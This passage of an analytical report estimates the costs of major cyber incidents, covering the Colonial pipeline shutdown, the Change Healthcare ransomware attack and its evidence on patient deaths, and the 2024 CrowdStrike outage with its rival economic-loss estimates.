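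If a region loses 70 per cent of its fuel supply and has stored enough to meet five days of normal demand, its tanks can make up the difference for about seven days. A one-week outage therefore causes no physical shortage unless people panic. A two-week outage leaves the region with only 30 per cent of its usual fuel for seven days, and a three-week outage does so for fourteen. People also give up their least important trips first, so each further day of shortage tends to hurt more than the last.

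Colonial restarted on the evening of 12 May, the day the Energy Department had named. The effects of the five-and-a-half-day shutdown are therefore a poor guide to what another five days would have done. Asked at the Senate hearing how much worse things could have become, Blount called it "an unknown we probably do not want to know". He had worried most about ambulances and other emergency services, and then about airports. A longer shutdown would also have forced Gulf Coast refineries to cut production further as their tanks filled, because they send 25 to 30 per cent of their output through Colonial and a smaller neighbouring pipeline.

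The daily cost would eventually have stopped rising. Tankers from Europe, which need at least ten days to arrive, could not have replaced the pipeline but would have eased shortages near the ports. Colonial could also have extended manual pumping if the computer repairs had taken longer. The worst days would probably have come in the second week, after local tanks had emptied and before much help had arrived.

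## The Change Healthcare attack, February 2024, and the evidence on patient deaths

The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 caused a much longer disruption than the Colonial shutdown. Change carries bills and payments between American doctors, hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Its main services were down for two to six weeks, and its clearinghouse took nine months to recover fully. UnitedHealth Group, which owns Change, reported a cost of $3.09 billion for 2024. Adjusted for inflation, that is about the total reported by the nine best-known NotPetya victims. Nobody has calculated how much hospitals and doctors lost, or found out whether any patients died as a result. The evidence on deaths comes instead from attacks on hospitals and on a London laboratory.

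### What Change Healthcare did

Before an insured American sees a doctor, the practice normally checks that the insurance is valid. Expensive treatment may also need the insurer's approval in advance (prior authorisation). After the visit, the practice sends the insurer a claim, an itemised bill that the insurer pays in full, in part or not at all. Each insurer has its own rules, so most practices send their claims to a clearinghouse, which checks them and forwards each one to the right insurer. Pharmacies do much the same in a few seconds while the customer waits.

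Change did all of these jobs. It handled 15 billion transactions a year and one in three patient records, and more than 100 critical functions depended mainly on it, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*.

Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told senators that Change Healthcare processed only about 6 per cent of all payments (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). But a company's national share is a poor guide to the damage its failure can do. When a practice sends every claim through one clearinghouse and that clearinghouse stops, the practice can still treat patients but can't bill for them, so it loses nearly all its income even if other clearinghouses are still running.

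Neprash, Dameff and Tully (2024) point out in *Cybersecurity Lessons From the Change Healthcare Attack* that many doctors had never heard of Change until it failed. They blame a market in which a few companies run services that everyone needs. Change had grown through a series of mergers, and they suspect that combining so many systems made it harder to defend.

### The break-in and the ransom

The attackers got in on 12 February with stolen login details for a remote-access portal. As with Colonial's forgotten account, a password was enough, because the portal lacked the second identity check that UnitedHealth's own policy required. Witty explained in his written *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* that the server was an old one from Change, which UnitedHealth had bought in late 2022.

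The attackers spent nine days moving through the network and copying data. On the morning of 21 February they locked Change's systems. UnitedHealth did not know how they had got in, so it cut Change's data centres off from everything else. Witty called this extremely disruptive but right, and said the malware never spread beyond Change. Colonial had shut down a pipeline that still worked, but the ransomware had already locked the systems Change needed. Engineers had to replace thousands of laptops and rebuild the data-centre network.

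UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom to BlackCat, a criminal group that supplied ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, for a share of the takings. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the affiliate behind the break-in accused BlackCat of keeping all the money. BlackCat then shut down, and in April a rival group offered the stolen data for sale. UnitedHealth had paid for a promise to destroy the data, and that promise was evidently not kept. The ransom was less than 1 per cent of the company's total cost from the attack.

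The attackers stole the data of 192.7 million people, more than half the country's population. Change first reported just over 500 to the government, then raised the figure to 100 million and later to 190 million, according to Nixon Peabody (2025), a law firm that represents hospitals and doctors affected by the attack. These people may suffer fraud or blackmail for years, but restoring every service overnight would not have reduced that harm.

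### How long each service was down

| Service | Restored | Days after the attack | How far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy claims | 7 March 2024 | 15 | 99% of pharmacies could process claims |
| Electronic payments | 15 March | 23 | Customers could start to reconnect |
| Medical claims | 23–24 March | 31–32 | The largest clearinghouses came back |
| Insurance checks | 3 April | 42 | Real-time checks worked again |
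| Clearinghouse, in full | By 20 November | 273 | Some other systems were still down |

The pharmacy figure comes from Witty. UnitedHealth Group (2024) announced the payments date in advance, and Cybersecurity Dive (2024) reported the return of the clearinghouses. UnitedHealth Group's status page, *Information on the Change Healthcare Cyber Response*, gives the date for insurance checks, and KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024) gives the November date.

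Some of these dates are uncertain. The status page dates the return of electronic payments to the week of 4 March, but the company announced on 7 March that they would not be available until the 15th. The date may depend on whether "restored" means that Change's system worked or that customers could use it. Hospitals and software suppliers had to reconnect one by one, and some wanted proof that reconnecting was safe. On 1 May, nearly seven weeks after the announced date, Change was processing only 86 per cent of its earlier payment volume.

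Witty also told senators that medical claims were flowing at near normal levels across the health system. This was partly because many customers had moved to other clearinghouses, so it doesn't show that Change itself had recovered. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024) dates the restoration of most systems to late April. In November, some pharmacy claims and record-exchange functions were still incomplete, according to TechRadar's *Huge US healthcare payment network finally restored after ransomware attack*. The status page described all services as restored by April 2025.

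An analyst could therefore set d, the number of days in the loss formula, anywhere from 15 to 273, an 18-fold range. Neprash, Dameff and Tully say it took "more than 3 weeks" to restore full functionality, which is much too short an estimate. About a month is reasonable for the medical claims that brought in most of the money.

### Getting by without it

Pharmacies had the most urgent problem, because a patient who can't afford to pay cash may leave without the medicine. Some pharmacists handed over medicines before they knew whether an insurer would pay. UnitedHealth's pharmacy-benefit business, Optum Rx, promised to reimburse them if they had believed in good faith that the patient was covered. UnitedHealth also suspended prior authorisation until the end of March for most outpatient care in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older people.

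Doctors and hospitals could submit claims by hand or send them through a competitor. UnitedHealth encouraged them to switch, offering its own second claims system and passing work to rival clearinghouses. But two thirds of hospitals found it difficult or very difficult to change clearinghouses, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024). For 81 per cent, the workarounds were only somewhat successful, and for another 11 per cent they did not work at all.

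Manual claims also contained more mistakes, and insurers rejected some for errors or for arriving late. Neprash, Dameff and Tully report that nearly two months after the attack, 85 per cent of respondents to an informal American Medical Association survey still had trouble submitting claims or receiving payment. Doctors with problems were probably more likely to answer, which may explain why the result differs from Witty's "near normal".

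### What it cost UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth's estimate of its costs for 2024 nearly doubled in nine months.

| When | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Up to $1.6 billion |
| July 2024 | $2.3 billion to $2.45 billion |
| October 2024 | $2.87 billion |
| January 2025 | $3.09 billion |

Even UnitedHealth's October forecast was too low. The company expected about $420 million of further costs for the rest of the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *UnitedHealth Bumps Change Hack Cost Estimate to Nearly $2.9B* (2024). Costs in the last quarter were $633 million, and the final total was nearly twice the $1.6 billion in Johansmeyer's list.

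In its annual results, UnitedHealth Group (2025) divides the $3.09 billion into $2.22 billion of direct response costs and $867 million of business disruption. The direct costs cover investigation, repair and help for doctors and hospitals. The disruption cost is mostly lost revenue at Optum Insight, the division that includes Change. Tax relief reduced the total cost to shareholders to $2.4 billion.

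UnitedHealth reported these figures in results that investors rely on, which makes them better evidence than most of the totals for WannaCry or NotPetya. Still, $3.09 billion is not quite the direct loss to the economy, because other organizations gained some of what UnitedHealth lost. Some of the lost revenue went to rival clearinghouses. The insurance business recorded $494 million of the direct costs, and some of that probably went to hospitals for treatment it would normally have questioned.

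But the figure covers only 2024. Customers were coming back by October but sending Change less work than before, because they now wanted a second or third supplier. The company expected further disruption costs in 2025, and it still faces lawsuits. A court has refused to dismiss Nebraska's case, according to HIPAA Journal, and federal courts have combined many others in Minnesota.

The attack cost UnitedHealth less than 1 per cent of its $400 billion revenue. Net earnings fell by $7.9 billion in 2024, but the company's $8.3 billion loss on selling its South American businesses more than accounts for the fall. A smaller owner might have gone bankrupt, and Change's customers would then have waited longer for repairs and loans.

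### Why the $9 billion in loans is not a loss

UnitedHealth lent $9.03 billion to doctors and hospitals that were not being paid. The loans replaced money that was late. A hospital that treats a patient in February and is paid in May has lost only three months' use of the money. Adding the loans to the $3.09 billion would therefore overstate the cost of the attack, giving a total of $12 billion and making it look costlier than NotPetya.

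The loans carried no interest or fees. Borrowers had repaid $4.5 billion by the end of 2024 and $5.5 billion by March 2025. Any amount never repaid would be a transfer from UnitedHealth to the borrowers, so the loans' real cost to the economy is the cost of financing them. UnitedHealth reports $273 million of its direct response costs below operating earnings, where interest appears, so this is probably what it paid to finance the loans. The $3.09 billion already includes this amount.

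Several other large figures reflect the same delay in payments. Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, advanced $2.55 billion to hospitals and similar providers and $717 million to doctors and others, according to the AAFP. By 22 March, Change had prepared more than $14 billion in charges for processing. These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some late payments twice. Charges also overstate what hospitals were owed, because insurers usually pay much less than the listed price.

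Many hospitals and doctors disliked the terms of the loans. Witty later acknowledged that the first offers were too small for many of them. He promised that nobody would have to repay until their business was back to normal, but some borrowers have accused UnitedHealth of demanding the money earlier. The law firm Nixon Peabody reports that a court criticised the company for sending borrowers misleading messages. The firm represents some of the providers, but the court's criticism is on record.

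### The hospital survey

The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, about a sixth of the country's total, between 9 and 12 March 2024. Of these, 94 per cent reported some financial impact, and more than half called it significant or serious. Seventy-four per cent reported a direct effect on patient care, and nearly 40 per cent had patients who struggled to get treatment because of delays in insurers' approvals.

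The survey also found that 82 per cent of hospitals had cash-flow problems. Of those, more than a third said the attack affected over half of their revenue, and nearly 60 per cent put the effect at $1 million a day or more. As shares of all hospitals, these figures are about 27 per cent and just under half. Later accounts often mistakenly apply the higher figures to all hospitals, and even the association's own summary gives 33 per cent as the share of all hospitals with more than half of their revenue disrupted.

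Delayed income of $1 million a day at just under half of 1,000 hospitals adds up to at least $450 million a day. That is well above the widely quoted estimate, from the first weeks of the outage, of $100 million a day for the whole health system. The larger figure is more consistent with $9 billion in loans. Both figures measure delayed income, so multiplying either by the length of the outage would not show how much was lost.

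The results probably overstate the typical effect. Hospitals in trouble had more reason to reply, and the association was pressing UnitedHealth and the government for help. The survey also took place near the worst point, after two and a half weeks without claims processing. The association reported that 60 per cent of hospitals needed between two weeks and three months to return to normal once Change was working again, but this must have been a forecast, because Change was not yet working in mid-March.

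### No total for hospitals and doctors

There is no reliable estimate of how much hospitals, doctors and pharmacies permanently lost. Nixon Peabody lists rejected claims, extra clerical work, missed payrolls and owners who spent their own savings, but gives no total. The courts in Minnesota will have to decide how to measure such losses. In June 2026 the AAFP was still advising practices on unpaid claims, loan repayments and lawsuits.

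A rough calculation puts the economic loss at a little under $5 billion, about half the usual figure for NotPetya. This is the sum of UnitedHealth's costs and the cost of extra work for providers, which would be $1.6 billion if 6,000 hospitals each spent $100,000 and 200,000 medical practices each spent $5,000. It excludes claims that insurers never paid. If those came to 5 per cent of the $14 billion backlog, providers would lose $700 million, but the insurers would keep it, so this would be another transfer. The amounts per hospital and practice are guesses, and the total could easily be wrong by a billion dollars or two.

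The total is small for an event that affected almost every hospital in the country, because the attack interrupted payment much more than care. Doctors kept seeing patients and sent the bills later. In the loss formula, N was very large and d was about a month, but s, the share of production interrupted, was small. A month-long failure of the systems hospitals use to treat patients would be far more dangerous.

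### Do cyberattacks on hospitals kill patients?

Hospitals use computers to read scans, dispense drugs, monitor patients and look up allergies, so losing them very likely harms patients. The harm is difficult to measure because hospital patients often die even when there is no attack, and a single attack affects too few patients for extra deaths to show up clearly. Researchers found no increase in deaths in English emergency departments after the WannaCry attack, but they could have missed a substantial one.

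The best evidence comes from a study of many attacks, *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, three health researchers at the University of Minnesota. They built a database of 374 ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations from 2016 to 2021. An earlier draft of the paper (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) reports that 74 of the attacks affected a total of 163 hospitals. The team linked this data to Medicare records, which show who was in hospital and who died there.

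Hospitals often send ambulances elsewhere during an attack, so the patients who arrive may be healthier or sicker than usual, and comparing death rates before and during the attack could be misleading. Neprash and her colleagues avoided this problem by comparing patients who were already in hospital when the attack began with patients who had gone home or died in the previous five weeks.

Another problem is that people in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than the average patient, because the sickest stay longest. The researchers therefore measured the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted it. They used two comparison groups: similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

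Neprash and colleagues show in their appendix that the attacks raised the death rate among these patients by 1.27 percentage points with the first group and 1.40 with the second. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.4 to 2.1 and from 0.5 to 2.3. The average death rate in the study was just under 4 per cent, so the increase is usually given as 34 to 38 per cent. But patients in hospital on a given day die more often than that average even without an attack. The appendix suggests their normal death rate is around 5 or 6 per cent, and relative to that rate the increase is closer to a fifth or a quarter.

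Patient volume fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The draft reports that Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44 per cent and that 26 per cent fewer patients arrived at emergency rooms by ambulance. Death rates rose most in the 31 attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, as one would expect if the attacks caused the increase.

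### How many deaths?

An earlier version of the study estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years, according to Paubox, a company that sells secure email. That version found increases in the death rate of 0.77 and 1.2 percentage points. Dividing the two estimates by these increases gives about 5,500 patients in both cases, presumably the number in the attacked hospitals. Applying the larger increases in the published paper to that number would give 70 to 77 deaths, with confidence intervals extending from about 20 to 125.

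That is about one death per attack. The largest attack in the draft affected 22 hospitals, so its proportionate share would be about ten deaths.

The true number of deaths may be several times higher. The data cover only people in traditional Medicare, which excludes most patients under 65 and everyone in a private Medicare Advantage plan. The estimate also excludes patients who arrived after an attack began and those whose ambulances had to travel further. According to the draft, deaths also rose, though by less, among patients admitted in the first week, but hospitals may have been admitting sicker people by then.

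There are also reasons to think the estimate is too high. The increase was 0.77 points in the draft, where it was only marginally significant, and 1.27 points in the published version, which compares attacked hospitals with a more closely matched group. Closer matching is an improvement, but a result that changes this much depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimates slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, and makes them less certain.

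More importantly, the draft found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, a measure that also counts deaths in hospital. Some patients who died in hospital may otherwise have died at home or in a hospice a few days later. Or the 30-day figures may be too noisy to show an extra percentage point. The attacks probably killed some people, but it is less certain how many of them would otherwise have lived for months or years.

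The evidence on neighbouring hospitals is mixed. They took in most of the patients that attacked hospitals could not treat, and Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths at these neighbouring hospitals. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of the research, cites a study of cardiac arrests near one attacked hospital, where the share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent. Cardiac arrests are rare, so a few patients can change that percentage a great deal. Both findings could be right, since a delay of minutes matters far more in a cardiac arrest than in most illnesses.

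### The death linked to Synnovis

On 3 June 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large hospitals in south-east London. The hospitals could process only a fraction of their usual tests, and they postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack.

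Unlike the Medicare study, this evidence comes from an investigation of one patient's care. Investigators found that a delay contributed to the death, but they did not claim that the patient would otherwise have survived. Such an investigation can link an attack to a particular person's death, which statistics can't do, but it misses deaths that nobody decides to examine.

The Synnovis attack is also a closer parallel to the Change attack than an attack on a hospital would be, because in both cases the attackers hit a supplier and doctors lost a service they relied on. Doctors needed Synnovis's service to treat patients, so the attack on it, though much smaller, could endanger lives more directly.

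The highest demonstrated death toll from a single cyberattack is therefore one if we count only deaths of particular patients that an investigation linked to the attack, and perhaps ten or a few dozen if we include statistical estimates. Both figures are far below the thousands of deaths that some AI policies use as a threshold.

### What nobody has measured for Change

No study has estimated deaths from the Change attack. Any deaths would most likely have come from missed medicines in the first two weeks or from treatment delayed while insurers' approvals were unavailable. Hospitals reported such delays in the survey, but it had no question about whether patients got worse or died.

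The outage could have caused a substantial number of deaths without a visible change in national statistics. If Change served a third of American patients, about 110 million people would have been exposed to the outage. If one in every 500,000 of them died because of it, that would be 220 deaths. Around 60,000 Americans die in a normal week, and that number varies by far more than 220 from week to week.

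The method that worked for hospital attacks would be hard to use here because it requires unaffected hospitals for comparison, and the American Hospital Association believes that every hospital in the country was affected to some degree. The CrowdStrike outage that July poses a similar problem because it also disrupted many hospitals at once. Researchers could instead compare hospitals or pharmacies that relied heavily on Change with those that used other clearinghouses. They would need to be careful, because data on treatment usually come from insurance claims, which the outage delayed.

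The long-term effects are also unknown. A clinic that used up its savings in 2024 might have closed a year later, leaving its patients further from a doctor. In July 2026 the University of Minnesota announced a $2.4 million project, led by Neprash, on the long-term effects of ransomware on rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The project will cover attacks on the hospitals themselves, so it may reveal little about what happened to the patients of hospitals and practices that relied on Change.

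## The CrowdStrike outage, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals went back to paper and some emergency call centres worked by hand. The outage was an accident, and most customers were working again within days. Like Change Healthcare, CrowdStrike was a single point of failure, a supplier whose failure stops many others, but it had customers in nearly every industry and many countries. The two published estimates of the economic loss are $1.7 billion and $5.4 billion. The higher estimate is probably closer to the truth, even though it covers only large American companies.

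### One field too many

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can detect every program that starts and every file that changes. If an ordinary program fails, Windows can close it and keep running, but an error in the kernel usually stops the whole machine. Falcon also loads early in start-up so that malicious software can't load before it.

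CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends customers small files that describe newly discovered methods of attack. These files contain data, not code, and in July 2024 they were not released in stages. A customer who had stayed on an older version of Falcon could therefore still receive a new file at the same time as everyone else.

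CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed so many machines. In February 2024 the company had added a feature to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition file gave each description of an attack 21 fields, but the code in Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm in the four updates CrowdStrike sent out for the feature in March and April, because every description had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon never had to look one up.

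On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two new descriptions, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. Falcon's list had only 20 values, so it read the memory just past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read. It treated the number there as a memory address, but the address was invalid and Windows crashed. The file containing the descriptions was now on the computer's disk, so Falcon could read it again after a restart, and many machines crashed repeatedly.

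Several safeguards could have prevented the outage. CrowdStrike had 12 automated tests for the feature, but all used a wildcard in the 21st field. The program that checked new files relied on the definition file, so it treated Falcon as supplying 21 values. Falcon did not check the length of the list before reading from it, and CrowdStrike did not run each new description through Falcon before release. Even if every test had missed the fault, a staged release would have limited the damage, because CrowdStrike would have seen the first few thousand crashes and could have stopped. It has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

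CrowdStrike wrote this account while facing legal claims, which gave it a reason to present the failure as an unlucky combination of small errors. But Microsoft reached the same conclusion about the immediate cause from crash reports on affected machines, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*.

### Why withdrawing the update was not enough

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 Universal Time and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Only computers that were online during that period received it. The release came just after midnight in New York, so many American office computers were switched off. In *CrowdStrike Disruption*, the actuary Cappelletti (2024) recalls finding his work computer stuck on an error screen on Monday morning because he had forgotten to shut it down on Thursday evening.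 A release at midday in New York would probably have crashed more American machines.

Microsoft put the figure at 8.5 million, under 1 per cent of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas*. Microsoft counted only machines whose owners had agreed to share crash reports, so the true number was higher. Even 8.5 million is roughly 30 to 40 times the usual count for WannaCry.

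Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for the rest, because a machine that crashes during start-up may never stay on long enough to download a correction. Somebody had to start the machine in safe mode, which leaves out most added software, then delete the file and restart, as Krebs on Security (2024) described on the day. This is easy, but large organisations had to do it thousands of times. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, 45,000 computers crashed, according to Healthcare Brew. Maersk reinstalled the same number of PCs after NotPetya, though deleting a file is much quicker than reinstalling everything. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, three days after the crash.

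CrowdStrike tracked the recovery by comparing the number of Windows machines with Falcon online to the number before the update. It was back above 97 per cent of the earlier level on 24 July and at about 99 per cent on 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the 29 July figure is close to a full recovery.

The 97 per cent covers all machines running Falcon, including those that never crashed, so it isn't the share of crashed machines that had been repaired. If half of all the machines had crashed, 97 per cent online would mean that 94 per cent of the crashed ones were working again, but if only a tenth had crashed, it would mean 70 per cent. Recovery after five days may therefore have been much less than 97 per cent complete, and a service may not be back to normal even when its computers are working.

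### Delta and the other airlines

Delta Air Lines took much longer to recover than its competitors. The outage disrupted every airline in the Fortune 500, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500*. United and British Airways also had trouble, according to Guidewire's *The Financial Impact of the CrowdStrike Global IT Outage* (2024). But Delta was still cancelling flights five days later. By 24 July it had cancelled more than 6,000, and the US Transportation Department opened an investigation into how it had treated passengers, according to RetailWire's *Delta Air Lines Fell Short of $4B in Q3*.

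Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in total. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) puts the number of flights cancelled or delayed worldwide at "more than 7,000", which must be far too low if Delta's count is right.

Delta described its losses in a regulatory filing, which Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces.

| Item | Effect on Delta |
|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $380 million |
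| Extra expenses, mainly reimbursing customers and paying crews | $170 million |
| Fuel saved on cancelled flights | –$50 million |
| Total | $500 million |

The total matches the "at least $500 million" that Delta said it would seek from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. A company seeking damages has an incentive to report a high figure, though misleading investors in a filing would be risky.

Delta's loss differs from the loss to the economy. Schlangenstein (2024) reported that the lost revenue was mostly refunds and compensation, which went to passengers. Competitors probably gained some of the sales that Delta lost. But Delta's figure includes passengers' own losses only to the extent that Delta compensated them. Assuming 130 passengers per cancelled flight, about 900,000 people had to change their plans. If each lost a day worth $200, the lost time was worth about $180 million.

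CrowdStrike and Delta disagree about who was to blame for the slow recovery. CrowdStrike accused Delta of using the outage as an excuse for its own failings, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike estimates the tech meltdown caused by its bungling*. Cappelletti reports that CrowdStrike also argues its contract limits its liability to less than $10 million.

CrowdStrike's file caused the initial failure, but it also crashed other airlines' computers, so it can't by itself explain why Delta took so much longer to recover. Cancelled flights leave planes and crews in the wrong cities, and an airline has to move them before it can return to its schedule. A small difference in how quickly two airlines repair their computers can therefore grow into a difference of several days in how long their disruptions last. The length of the interruption in days, d in the loss formula, depended on the victim as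 well as the fault.

### Two estimates of the economic loss

The $5.4 billion estimate comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors online services and sells insurance against their failure. The $1.7 billion estimate comes from Cyence, which also produced the early WannaCry totals and now belongs to the software company Guidewire. Parametrix also estimated insurers' losses, as did the risk modeller CyberCube, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, the insurer Coalition and the rating agency Fitch.

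| Estimate | Made by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion | Parametrix | Direct loss of the Fortune 500, without Microsoft |
| $1 billion to $3 billion, best estimate $1.7 billion | Cyence | Business interruption, before any insurance terms |
| $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion | Parametrix | Insured part of its $5.4 billion |
| $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion | CyberCube | Insured loss worldwide, separate cyber policies only |
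| $0.3 billion to $1 billion | Guy Carpenter | Insured loss of the cyber insurance industry |
| $0.3 billion to $0.9 billion | Coalition | Insured loss in the United States |
| "Mid-to-high single digit" billions | Fitch | Insured loss worldwide |

Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted 124 of the 499 companies it examined. It then used its own financial model to estimate their lost revenue and extra costs, which averaged about $44 million per affected company. Healthcare lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by banking at $1.15 billion and airlines at $0.86 billion. Parametrix left out Microsoft because of its part in the event.

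The estimate is too low as a worldwide total because it omits downstream losses and most of CrowdStrike's nearly 24,000 customers, including all foreign companies and all smaller American ones. But it may overstate the losses it does cover. Parametrix does not explain how its model calculates a loss, or say whether it subtracts work that companies caught up on later. Parametrix also sells insurance against outages, so a high estimate is good for its business.

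Guidewire gives even less detail about the Cyence estimate, and doesn't say how many companies it covers, in which countries, or how long they were down. It cites a general rule that an IT outage costs a mid-sized business $5,600 a minute, and that a significant one lasts 18.5 hours on average. At those rates, each affected company would lose about $6.2 million, and $1.7 billion would cover only about 270 companies. Cyence must have used much lower costs or a very small number of victims. Lower costs are more likely, since figures like $5,600 a minute tend not to account for the work a company can still do without its computers.

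Delta's filing provides a better test. Its $500 million loss is 58 per cent of Parametrix's estimate for all the airlines in the Fortune 500, which would leave $360 million for the others. That is plausible, because they recovered faster. But Delta's loss is also nearly 30 per cent of Cyence's best estimate, $1.7 billion, and half of its lowest. If the best estimate was right, every other company in the world lost only $1.2 billion combined. That looks too low, although the comparison isn't exact, because some of Delta's compensation to customers may not count as business interruption.

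The cost per machine supports the same conclusion. A total of $1.7 billion works out to $200 for each of the 8.5 million computers, and $5.4 billion to about $640. Repairing a machine by hand and losing a day of one employee's work could easily cost more than $200. The cost would have been far higher for a crashed server or check-in system and might have been almost nothing for a spare laptop.

CrowdStrike's own losses show that share prices can be a misleading measure of damage. The company had at one point lost more than $20 billion in market value, according to ABC News, but by late August the loss had narrowed to about $10 billion. CrowdStrike put the effect on its sales at $60 million. Investors were probably also worried about lawsuits and lost customers, but the size of the market loss depends heavily on the date chosen.

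### Why Johansmeyer preferred the lower estimate

Johansmeyer puts the outage at $1.7 billion in his list of costly cyber events. *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* (Johansmeyer, 2024), written soon after the outage, gives two reasons. Parametrix's figure would make the outage more expensive than WannaCry, which he considered unrealistic, and insurers had told him that the economic loss was not far above the insured loss.

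The comparison with WannaCry is weak. His figure for WannaCry, about $5 billion after inflation, is another early Cyence estimate and probably at least twice the true cost. The CrowdStrike outage also crashed many times more machines, including those of major airlines and banks, so it could well have cost more.

The argument from insurance is more serious. In his later article, Johansmeyer divides an insured loss of $500 million by 10 per cent, a common estimate of the share of cyber losses that insurance covers, and gets $5 billion, close to Parametrix's figure. He rejects this result because economic losses were not far above insured losses in three other recent events: the attacks on Change Healthcare and CDK, and the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit.

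Johansmeyer's calculation would be poor evidence for Parametrix's estimate in any case. Parametrix took 10 to 20 per cent of $5.4 billion to get its estimate of insured losses, so dividing the lower figure by 10 per cent just gives $5.4 billion again. The three comparisons don't support Cyence either. His figure for Change Healthcare is about half of what UnitedHealth alone reported, and his MOVEit figure comes from informal interviews with insurers, who know much more about insured losses than uninsured ones.

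The terms of cyber insurance are also a good reason to expect a large gap between the insured and economic losses from this outage. Policies usually pay for business interruption only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, according to Guy Carpenter, and many companies had recovered by then. If a policy has an eight-hour waiting period and pays only for later hours, a company that is down for ten hours can claim for two of them, or a fifth of its interruption. Some policies cover only malicious attacks, which would exclude an accident like this one.

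The worldwide economic loss is therefore more likely to have been around $5 billion than $1.7 billion. It may have been higher, since Parametrix counted so few of the victims, but nobody has published an estimate that covers all of them.

### What insurers paid for

Guy Carpenter based its estimate on simulated events in insurers' existing risk models. It chose the events most like the outage, then adjusted them for the affected versions of Windows, CrowdStrike's market share and the length of the disruption. It counted only business interruption, at the insured company or at a supplier. An accident involves little of the forensic work, data recovery and extortion that make attacks expensive for insurers. Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected less than 1 per cent of companies with cyber insurance.

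The estimates from Guy Carpenter, CyberCube, Coalition and Parametrix overlap, but Fitch's preliminary estimate of $5 billion to $9 billion in insured losses does not fit with them. Fortune (2024) concluded that the vast majority of the damage was uninsured. If Fitch's figure were right and insurers had covered 10 to 20 per cent of the total, the economic loss would have been between $25 billion and $90 billion. No other evidence suggests a loss of that size.

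CyberCube said the outage could be the largest loss in the 20-year history of insurance policies specifically for cyber risks. NotPetya probably cost insurers more, but mostly under ordinary property policies. CyberCube's model also predicts a loss of this size every two to six years, or three to ten times in 20 years. The two statements are compatible only because the cyber insurance market has grown so much. A decade earlier, fewer companies had cover, so the same outage would have produced far fewer claims.

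In a loss that CyberCube expects once in 200 years, insurers would pay out 234 per cent of their annual premiums. With premiums of $15 billion, that is about $35 billion, at least 23 times CyberCube's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage.

### How many hospitals lost services?

A study published in *JAMA Network Open* on the first anniversary of the outage tried to count the affected American hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, researchers led by a team at the University of California San Diego compared how hospital systems responded before, during and after the crash. Without needing the hospitals' cooperation, they contacted public internet addresses and the connections that let outside software request patient records at regular intervals. They counted a system as disrupted if it stopped answering on 19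 July.

The study covered 2,232 hospitals that use Epic's medical-records software. It found disruptions at 759 of them, or 34 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). The researchers identified 1,098 separate services that had failed.

| Type of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Used in patient care | 239 | Medical imaging, staff access to records, appointment booking |
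| Hospital operations | 169 | Email, staff scheduling, security cameras |
| Research | 58 | – |
| Unidentified or not relevant | 632 | Test systems, teaching websites |

Many of the services recovered within six hours, and 43 were down for more than 48 hours.

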